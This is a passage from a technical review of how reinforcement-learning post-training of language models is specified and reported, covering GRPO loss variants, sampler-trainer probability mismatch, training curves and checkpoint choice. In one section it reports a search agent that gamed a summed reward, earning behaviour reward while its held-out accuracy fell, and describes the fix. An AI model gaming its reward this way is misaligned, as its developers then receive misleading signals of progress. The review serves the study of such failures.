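In software, most of these are options in a single GRPO program. *grpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's documentation, lists loss types including "dapo", "dr_grpo", "grpo", "bnpo", "cispo" and "sapo". The documentation recommends against "grpo", and the default is "dapo", so a user who runs TRL's GRPO program with the default loss doesn't get the GRPO loss as published. swift has since added another type, FIPO, which weights each token by how much the policy has shifted on the tokens after it.

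Defaults differ among libraries.

| Library | Averaging | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | All tokens in the batch | None (β = 0) |
| verl | All tokens ("token-mean") | Not in the loss unless the user switches it on |
| OpenRLHF | Per answer, in the PPO code of March 2025 | In the reward unless a setting moves it to the loss |

verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page advises users to switch on the KL loss for GRPO, but all of its GRPO example scripts average over all tokens because the original averaging may be unstable for long chains of thought. Following the page closely thus gives a loss with GRPO's KL term and DAPO's averaging. In nano-verl, a derivative of verl, the KL loss uses K3 under the name "low_var_kl" with a coefficient of 0.001. The version matters as well as the library. Liu, Chen and colleagues found division by answer length in verl's PPO code in March 2025,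 whereas the later documentation gives "token-mean" as the default.

Software recipes don't always match the papers they are meant to reproduce. The original GRPO paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives several hyperparameters, including a β of 0.04. The GRPO recipe in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of recipes for TRL, instead uses DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, with an incorrect note that the GRPO paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters. Zheng and colleagues omitted the KL term from their GSPO formulas "for brevity", which leaves open whether they used one. Hugging Face's GSPO recipe sets β to 0 and cites a comment on a GitHub code change as its source.

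"GRPO" can refer to any of several losses, so a paper that reports an improvement over it has to give the complete configuration of both the baseline and the new method.

### How much of the recipe is necessary?

*Tricks or Traps?* examined whether the growing list of techniques was needed. Its Lite PPO uses PPO's clipped loss without a value network and adds two techniques. The first subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, and the second averages the loss over all tokens. Lite PPO does not use dynamic sampling, a higher clipping limit or a length penalty.

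Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's avoids extreme advantages on easy prompts. If 15 of 16 answers are right, the group's standard deviation is 0.24 and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.9. With a batch standard deviation of 0.5, it would get −1.9.

Lite PPO had a higher average score than GRPO and DAPO across six mathematics benchmarks, on both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. On the 4B model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. Every run used the same software, with 128 prompts per batch, 8 answers per prompt and training sets of 5,000 problems, so differences in code or data can't explain the gap.

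The published configuration lists a single training seed, and the shaded bands around the curves show variation within a run rather than between runs. The team chose the two techniques after testing them on the same models and benchmarks used to evaluate the combination, which favours it. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and Lite PPO is compared with GRPO and DAPO only on base models. The team also found that averaging over all tokens was worse for post-trained models, so Lite PPO may not suit them.

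The choice of divisor is also less settled than the recipe suggests. Lite PPO divides by the batch's standard deviation, although removing this division made training more stable in a separate test on easy problems. The experiment behind the choice compared the group's standard deviation with the batch's. It did not test subtracting the group mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does.

Lite PPO also illustrates the naming problem. It uses a group baseline and no value network, so it is as close to GRPO as to PPO, and it differs from published GRPO mainly in two divisors and the missing KL term. The experiment shows why a paper that combines many techniques should compare them with a simple, well-tuned baseline. DAPO's other techniques may still help in the setting where DAPO tested them, a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 20,480 tokens, since answers in this experiment were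 limited to about 8,000 tokens.

### What to state

The clearest specification is the complete objective, printed as the code computes it, together with the code revision, library version and full configuration. A paper should also state:

- the baseline and the divisor of the advantage, and whether each comes from the group or the batch;
- the averaging rule, including whether a token count covers an answer, a prompt's group, a process or the whole batch, and the value of any constant;
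- the definition of the probability ratio, both clipping limits, the number of updates per batch of rollouts and the share of tokens clipped;
- the KL estimator, its placement, β and whether scaling of the advantage also affects the penalty, or a plain statement that there is no KL term;
- the number of rollouts sampled as well as the number used, if the method discards any.

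## Specifying how training answers are generated

In most reinforcement learning runs, one program generates the answers and another trains the model on them. Both use the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and this difference alone can make an improving run collapse. To reproduce a run, a reader needs the settings of both programs and a measurement of how much their probabilities differ.

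### The loop between sampler and trainer

The sampler is software for fast text generation, usually vLLM or SGLang. The trainer is software for computing gradients, such as FSDP or Megatron. In the simplest arrangement, they take turns:

1. The trainer copies its current weights to the sampler.
2. The sampler writes several answers to each prompt and records the probability of every token it chose.
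3. The reward code scores the answers.
4. The trainer reads the answers and computes its own probabilities for the same tokens.
5. The trainer makes one or more updates, and the loop starts again.

The old probability in the clipped objective's ratio can come from step 2 or step 4. Formulas often write π_old for both, so a paper needs to specify which one its code used.

### Settings that shape the data

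Temperature controls how varied the answers are. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.6 changes two tokens' probabilities from 80% and 20% to 91% and 9%. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, a top-p of 0.95 drops the last one, and rescaling raises the first to 62.5%.

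Both settings also affect the loss. If the sampler runs at a temperature of 0.6 but the trainer computes probabilities at 1.0, the trainer assigns the rarer token in the first example a 20% chance when its actual chance was 9%. Top-p also excludes some tokens, and reweighting can't restore tokens that the sampler never produces. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two programs' probabilities, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 without top-p to make the values comparable. A paper should report both settings and whether the trainer also applies them.

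The number of answers per prompt affects which prompts contribute to training, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 34% of groups of 8 and 56% of groups of 16 will contain at least one right answer. A batch of 2,048 rollouts on such prompts could therefore contain about 86 useful groups of 8 or 72 useful groups of 16.

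A paper should state what the maximum length covers as well as its value. For example, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives separate limits of 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 30,720 for the answer. For agents, a paper should also state whether text returned by tools counts towards the limit. How the software treats cut-off answers may not be obvious from its output. For example, Masters and colleagues found that the library Agent-R1 recorded answers cut off at the limit as complete.

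The number of updates per batch can have a large effect. Ma and colleagues trained the same model with plain GRPO on batches of 2,048 answers. Its best average on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.8 with eight updates per batch and 62.2 with one. The learning rate also differed (10⁻⁶ with eight updates and 3×10⁻⁶ with one), so the number of updates may not explain the whole gap.

### How small differences add up

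Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a 4-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer in parallel, and the two often add the same numbers in different orders. The resulting difference in token probabilities is called the training-inference mismatch.

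The sampler and the trainer assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found small average gaps in log-probability during a run with Qwen3-1.7B, but gaps near 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, for a few tokens. In one answer from Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a new paragraph.

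Over a long answer, a systematic gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities matters much more than random errors. Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens and the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 in the same direction at every token. The gaps add up to 10, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the errors are instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, which is ten times the systematic gap, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The two probabilities then typically differ by less than a factor of e, or about 2.7.

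Systematic gaps of this size do occur. Ma and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, through SGLang and Megatron. They estimated a KL divergence of 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. At 0.0015 per token, the sampler's log-probability for a 10,000-token answer exceeds the trainer's by about 15 on average, or a factor of several million in probability.

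### Collapse from mismatch alone

The 2026 diagnostic study introduced VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The team then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B twice with a simple policy-gradient method, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The mismatch between sampler and trainer probabilities was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause collapse without a bad reward or a badly chosen learning rate.

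With GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, training failed with both sources of the old probabilities (π_old). When the trainer recomputed them, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the code used the sampler's recorded values, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse further. Training with VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93 and was also stable with two other seeds.

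In the recomputed run, the estimated divergence between the old and new policies, a usual warning sign, stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The trainer computed both policies' probabilities, so comparing them could not show how far they were from the sampler's. Plotting only this divergence may therefore fail to reveal the cause of a collapse. The gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities is more informative, because Qi and colleagues found that it grew before every collapse they saw.

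Marek and Ryabinin explain why such small errors accumulate. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in an answer, and that the trainer gives the first a probability of 50% and the sampler 51%. Every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The push on the first token's log-odds is +0.5 when the sampler picks it and −0.5 when it picks the other. On average, the push is

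$$0.51\times0.5-0.49\times0.5=0.01$$

so training makes the first token more likely for no reason. The trainer then copies its weights back to the sampler, which still leans the same way relative to the trainer, and the next update adds to the error. Marek and Ryabinin call this push drift. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces it but doesn't remove it, because a promising half-finished answer still has an above-average expected reward.

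### Corrections in the loss

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies a token's update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 5% and the trainer gives it 20%, the multiplier is 4. A few extreme ratios can dominate the overall update, so most methods limit them. With a limit of 2, truncated importance sampling (TIS) would reduce this token's multiplier to 2, while a masking method would leave the token out.

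*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on three mixture-of-experts models, each trained on GSM8K with three seeds. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for most of the options.

| Treatment of the mismatch | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
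| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 numbers, ratio unchanged | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last row, CIS, is the paper's own method. The same numerical disagreement changes the ratio far more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. A shift of 1 in log-odds gives a ratio of 2.55 for a token to which the trainer assigns 10%, but only 1.02 for a token at 99%. A fixed cap therefore acts mainly on unlikely tokens, so CIS tightens the cap as the token's probability rises. CIS leads IcePop by less than one point on every model, with standard deviations across seeds of up to 0.7, so it may not be reliably better.

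The cap matters more than the choice between these methods. On Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the average score from 31.4 to 8.9, far below the untrained model's, although the tighter cap affected only 4.3% of tokens. Both runs used TIS, so a paper needs to report the cap as well as the method.

In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, TIS alone raised GRPO's peak training accuracy from 73% to 82%, but the run still collapsed. The VeXact team nearly matched the zero-mismatch run by combining TIS with a second rule that rejected whole answers when their total mismatch was too large.

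Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, removes drift without using a ratio. It subtracts the average push at each position, calculated with the sampler's probabilities. In the two-token example, the pushes become 0.49 and −0.51, which average zero under the sampler. For a token y_t with reward or advantage R, the update is

$$R\Big(\nabla_\theta\log p(y_t)-\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)\Big)$$

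where p is the trainer's distribution, q is the sampler's, and v runs over the vocabulary. Storing q in full for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer, which added less than 1% to the running time.

Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base by making the sampler's arithmetic progressively coarser. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also reduced the sampler's cache of earlier tokens to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. In the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%. Score centering therefore had a clear advantage only under a mismatch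 that few teams would accept. They chose this mismatch as a stand-in for much longer runs with milder mismatch, which they did not have the resources to test. Lambert lists score centering as in industrial use by December 2026.

### Corrections in the arithmetic

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the number format. Most training uses bfloat16 (BF16), which covers a very wide range of values but has only 7 bits for the fraction, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 also takes 16 bits but uses 10 for the fraction, so the next number after 1 is 1.00098. In their measurements, switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

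They tested the switch from BF16 to FP16 on 1,460 problems that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, training collapsed with every correction except one that weighted or rejected whole answers, which peaked at 95% training accuracy and 34% on AIME 2024. In FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99% and 39%. FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, with a maximum value of about 65,000, so training needs an extra scaling step to keep small gradients from vanishing and to catch overflows.

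Yu and colleagues found almost no benefit from FP16, with gains of at most 0.3 points over no correction. However, their uncorrected runs did not collapse, so greater stability could not help much. Qi and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs did benefit, but all of them combined FP16 with a ratio correction. FP16 also does not ensure that the two programs choose the same experts.

In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of expert causes a large part of the divergence between the sampler and the trainer. When two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one processes the token. Ma and colleagues found that, in at least one layer, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in the trainer than in the sampler. Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts. It halved the measured divergence, to nearly the level of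 the model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45%.

The table shows results for two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. Runs lasted at most 180 steps.

| Method | Fine-tuned model: best average | Collapse | Base model: best average | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 | 69.2 | None |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None | 70.7 | None |
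| GRPO with both | 70.1 | None | 69.2 | None |

The evidence that replay prevents collapse is convincing. Replay also stabilized a software-engineering agent that collapsed after about 90 steps without it. The 1.5-point lead over TIS on the base model is less convincing, because each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, and that checkpoint was chosen using the test benchmarks.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of "routing replay". The first, the kind meant here, reuses the sampler's choices of experts. The second, which the GSPO paper used as its workaround, reuses the choices the trainer made with the old weights. This keeps the experts fixed across several updates but does not remove the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. It has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

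### Asynchronous training

Alternating between generating answers and training on them leaves hardware idle, because the trainer has to wait for the slowest answer. In agentic coding, some rollouts finish in minutes and others take hours or days. Many systems therefore let the sampler keep generating while the trainer updates the weights. The resulting lag, or staleness, is the number of updates between the weights that generated a token and the weights being trained on it.

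Tokens in the same answer can have different lags. Suppose the sampler starts an answer with the weights from step 92, switches to the weights from step 96 partway through, and finishes in time for the answer to be used in training at step 100. The early tokens have a lag of 8 and the late ones a lag of 4. To reproduce the training, readers need to know whether weights can change in the middle of an answer and, if so, whether the sampler recomputes its cache for the earlier tokens.

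Two systems with about the same maximum lag can have very different schedules. If the sampler receives new weights only every 64 updates, lags are spread evenly from 0 to 63, whereas a system that refreshes constantly but permits a lag of 64 may have an average lag of 2 or 3. The rule for answers over the lag limit also matters, because discarding them removes mostly long answers and may shift the training data towards easy problems.

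Marek and Ryabinin tested the harsher schedule on Qwen3-0.6B. Score centering combined with TIS or masking did best, ahead of score centering alone. PPO and DAPO didn't collapse with stale answers, but they did when the sampler used 8-bit integers. Their clipping limits how far the policy moves between updates, but rounding errors don't come from that movement. A method that works despite lag may therefore fail with a lower-precision sampler, so a paper should report lag and precision separately.

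The answers can even come from a different model. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a shared pool of answers. Without correction, both did much worse than when trained alone. Using TIS and a filter that dropped below-average answers the learner would have been very unlikely to write, both models recovered to about the accuracy they reached alone. The paper's text gives the batch size as 24 but its table of settings gives 16, so anyone trying to reproduce the training exactly would have to guess which was used.

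### Tokenisers and software versions

Mismatches can also arise because the trainer processes different tokens from the sampler. The sampler produces token numbers, but many pipelines convert them to text and have the trainer tokenise the text again. The same word can then be split differently, so the trainer assigns probabilities to tokens that the sampler did not produce. Similarly, if a chat template adds an empty pair of thinking tags when the trainer rebuilds the conversation, the trainer conditions every later probability on text that was not in the sampler's context. Masters and colleagues cite a public report of a tokenisation divergence in verl that several users reproduced independently. Passing the original token numbers to the trainer avoids the problem. Higher precision doesn't help, because the errors don't come from rounding.

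Software versions matter for the same reason as precision. In August 2026, contributors to FlashInfer, a library that many samplers use for attention, fixed its handling of extreme negative values. Marek and Ryabinin cite this as an example of a hard-to-detect bug that makes two programs produce different results. Even with the same seed and settings, a sampler may generate different answers with a version of the library from before the fix than with a later one.

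The choice of training framework can visibly change results. Qi and colleagues ran plain GRPO in BF16 on the same problems in two frameworks, and training accuracy peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat before collapsing in both. They had also corrected a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO, so the official release would not reproduce their runs. A version number is enough only if the paper also publishes any local changes.

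### What deterministic inference fixes

Even with a fixed seed, a sampler can give two different answers to the same prompt. Inference software groups requests into batches, and the batch size can change which low-level routine runs and the order in which it adds numbers. This can change a token, which can then change the rest of the answer. Batch-invariant routines keep the order of operations the same for every batch size, so the answer doesn't depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. This makes the sampler repeatable on the same hardware and software, but usually slows it down.

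Making the sampler deterministic doesn't make it agree with the trainer. It can still be off by the same amount every time, and that consistent bias can cause drift. VeXact reached zero mismatch only because it combined batch-invariant routines with the trainer's own model code. Deterministic routines alone also can't make an asynchronous run repeatable, since the weights used to generate each token depend on how long the other answers take.

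### What to state

For the generation of training answers, a paper should give:

- the temperature, top-p and any other sampling limits, the prompts per batch, answers per prompt and updates per batch, and the source of the old probabilities;
- the token limits, the share of answers cut off, and the number of rollouts discarded for any reason;
- the exact versions of the sampler, the trainer and their main libraries, with local changes, and the type and number of GPUs for each program;
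- the number format of the weights, activations and cache in each program, and of the stored log-probabilities;
- the correction method, its thresholds, whether it acts on tokens or whole answers, and the kind of routing replay;
- the average and maximum lag, whether weights change within an answer, and what happens to answers over the limit;
- whether the trainer receives the sampler's token numbers or tokenises the text again.

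The paper should also plot the measured gap in log-probabilities over the whole run, showing both the signed average and some measure of the extremes. The signed average shows any systematic gap, which does not cancel over a long answer as random errors largely do. For the extremes, Ma and colleagues use the share of tokens for which the two programs' probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This share stayed below 0.01% in their runs with replay and passed 10% in a run that collapsed.

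## Reporting the course of training and the choice of checkpoint

A final score doesn't show whether the policy was still improving when training ended or had done better a few hundred steps earlier. To judge a run, readers need its training curves, its length and the rule the developers used to pick the published checkpoint.

### Which curves to publish

| Curve | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Reward, one line per component | Shows which term produced a rise in the total |
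| Accuracy on held-out problems | Shows whether a rise in reward reflects a better policy |
| Entropy | Shows how varied the policy's next tokens still are |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Shows how far the policy has moved, with or without a KL penalty |
| Answer length, right and wrong answers apart | Shows whether extra length goes with correct answers |
| Share of answers cut off | Shows how often the token limit decides the reward |
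| Share of prompts with no signal | Split into all right and all wrong, shows whether the prompts are too easy or too hard |
| Gradient norm, before any cap | Shows whether a few batches cause unusually large updates |

The reward curve can mislead if the code drops prompts that the policy always or never solves before averaging the reward. Suppose that early in training the policy always solves 40 of 100 prompts, never solves 20 and solves the rest half the time. Its average reward is 0.6. Later it always solves 70, never solves 10 and solves the rest half the time, for an average of 0.8. With the filter, the plotted reward is 0.5 both times. The curve should therefore include every sampled answer.

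Training reward is also a poor way to compare runs that use different data mixtures. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared runs trained on a single domain with a run trained on mixed data. The single-domain runs reached higher reward in their own domains, but the mixed run did as well or better on benchmarks. In a run trained only on instruction following, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell, so held-out tests should include a task outside the training domain.

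### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At one position it is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary, and software averages it over all positions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split has 0.20.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful tokens more likely. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so far that the answers to a prompt become nearly identical and all get the same reward, so the training signal disappears. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, documents a case in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, comparable to a two-token choice going from 95–5 to 99–1, and learning stalled even though nothing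 crashed. The signs of collapse are an early fall in entropy, a growing share of prompts with no signal, and a flat reward.

Verma then rewarded the agent for entropy. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one caused the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the policy spreads its probability so widely that it writes incoherent text. A simple case shows why the right bonus is hard to find. Suppose one next token earns a reward of 1 and 100,000 others earn 0. The policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy gives the good token a probability of

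$$\frac{1}{1+100{,}000\,e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

This is 99.98% at α = 0.05 and 18% at α = 0.1. In an entropy explosion, entropy climbs while reward and held-out accuracy stall or fall. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) explains that this happens because noise dominates the gradients.

In Verma's runs, raising the upper clipping limit only delayed entropy collapse. Entropy stabilized after Verma also blocked updates on the 0.02% of tokens that most strongly combined high probability with high advantage.

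Entropy can fall even when training succeeds. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, saw entropy fall in all their experiments, including the successful ones. Two of their runs, with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, had almost the same entropy at every step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on benchmarks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, found lower performance when entropy was low throughout a run, but little effect when it differed only in the final steps. The whole entropy curve is therefore more useful than its last value, and papers should report held-out accuracy alongside it.

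### More length or more reward, but not more accuracy

Longer answers can be a sign of progress. During reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 7B, answers first got slightly shorter and then slowly longer, while reward rose in every domain. Growing length is a warning sign when accuracy stops rising and more answers hit the token limit.

Khatri and colleagues report that, with 768 answers per batch, runs usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and didn't recover without intervention. A plain GRPO run failed this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In a stable 8-billion-parameter run, the share of cut-off answers stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. This threshold probably depends on batch size, since a larger batch has more complete answers left to learn from.

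Cut-off answers may be a symptom of another problem. Verma rewarded the search agent with a sum of five terms, one for correctness and four for behaviour, such as grounding the answer in retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. These are the figures for two points in the run:

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% |

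The reward looked good while the agent got worse. About 88% of its answers counted as grounded at step 1,000, so a plot of the separate reward terms would have shown where the reward came from. At step 1,302, answer length and the share of cut-off answers rose sharply and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The cause was that the reward terms were summed, so wrong answers also earned reward. Verma therefore multiplied the four behaviour terms by F·σ(F), where F is the F1 score of the answer. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one, and Verma reports that it ended the reward hacking. The same divergence occurs with learned reward models, where it is called over-optimisation.

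### The step count is part of the result

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
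| GPQA | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.8 points on AIME 2024 after 750 steps and 4.6 points after 2,300 steps, with the same method and data. Extending the run lowered the AlpacaEval score by a further five points and took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of compute and note that performance had not fully saturated, so the 2,300-step results don't show the most the recipe can achieve.

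The number of answers in a training step varies between studies. Khatri and colleagues trained on 768 answers per step in their standard setup. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 per step. Two hundred steps therefore cover about 154,000 answers in the first study and 1.6 million in the second.

GPU-hours depend on the software, so a paper should also give the number of steps, answers and generated tokens. An early Olmo 3 run took 14 days on nine machines to go through its data once. With faster sampling software, five machines did it in seven days, using 28% of the machine time.

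### ScaleRL: the final level and the speed of reaching it

Khatri and colleagues tried to separate how good a recipe can get from how quickly it gets there. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted the curve

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

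where C is the compute used, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the level that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness.

The fitted values for two runs show why the distinction matters. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer, A was 0.610, B 1.92 and C_mid 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of 32,000, A was 0.645, B 1.89 and C_mid 11,272. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.40, the curves give:

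| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A study that stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would recommend the wrong limit for anyone planning a longer run.

The team combined its best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. Several choices changed the final level:

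| Change | Fitted final level |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| Token limit from 14,000 to 32,000 | 0.610 → 0.645 |
| Batch from 512 to 2,048 answers | 0.605 → 0.645 |
| Mixture-of-experts model (Llama 4 Scout) in place of the 8B model | 0.610 → 0.710 |

Replacing DAPO's loss also raised the level, as did tuning its upper clipping limit. The paper's standard batch of 768 counts answers, but one passage gives the largest batch as "2048 prompts", which would be 32,768 answers at 16 per prompt. Elsewhere the paper describes the increase in batch size as 2.5-fold, which fits only if 2,048 also counts answers.

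The paper's abstract says that loss aggregation, advantage normalisation, curriculum and the method for asynchronous training mainly affect speed. All parts of the paper agree on this only for normalisation. The paper also reports the highest final level for one of three rules for averaging the loss, and a higher level when the code stops resampling prompts the policy has mastered. An appendix lists the asynchronous method as one of the few choices that shift the final level.

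The strongest evidence that details affect only speed comes from runs of 16,000 GPU-hours that each undid one choice in the finished recipe. The final levels all agreed to within about 0.02, the margin of error the team estimated from three repeat runs. Even removing 32-bit arithmetic made little difference, although adding it had raised the earlier baseline by nine points and also helped the mixture-of-experts model. How much a detail matters therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

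### Does a detail that affects only speed need reporting?

Omitting a setting that changes only the speed of training matters less if runs have nearly levelled off, because a team that guesses it wrongly should still reach about the same level. Suppose a setting doubles C_mid from 2,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours, with R₀ = 0.40, A = 0.61 and B = 1.9 in both cases. The pass rates differ by only 0.2 points at 50,000 GPU-hours, but at 4,000 they differ by 6.6 points, which a reader would see as a failed reproduction.

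Later work also suggests that the ceiling is harder to measure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that it can't be identified reliably unless a run is long enough to reach it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fitting ScaleRL's curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to scores up to step 200, then training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200. Afterward, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off.

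Their predictions held up well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning. This matters because Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems from the training collection. In their small-batch runs, performance stagnated on outside benchmarks while still improving on those problems, so a setting that looks harmless on problems from the training collection may still limit progress on outside benchmarks.

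Researchers don't agree on which settings affect the speed of training and which affect the final level of performance. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists loss design and numerical precision among the choices that more directly affect speed, but in ScaleRL's first experiments both changed the final level. A run that collapses also never reaches the ceiling its fitted curve predicts.

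Omitting the normalisation rule matters little if a paper's curves show a stable run that has flattened out, but if the paper reports only one score after a few hundred steps, the undisclosed rule can account for the whole result.

### How developers choose a checkpoint

Most published models were selected from several candidates. For the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, training with each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They picked candidates by their scores on the team's evaluation suite, then asked them a series of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests". The final SFT model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, so a reimplementer needs both rates and the weight given to each checkpoint. For Olmo 3.1, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run.

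The paper is unusually open about this, and none of it is improper. Informal testing can catch faults that benchmarks miss, but nobody can repeat it without the questions and some description of what counted as a good reply.

Choosing by benchmark score is riskier when the same benchmark supplies the published result. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only through the random sampling of answers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With one attempt at each of AIME's 30 problems and a 50% chance on each, the standard deviation is

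$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}=9.1\ \text{points}$$

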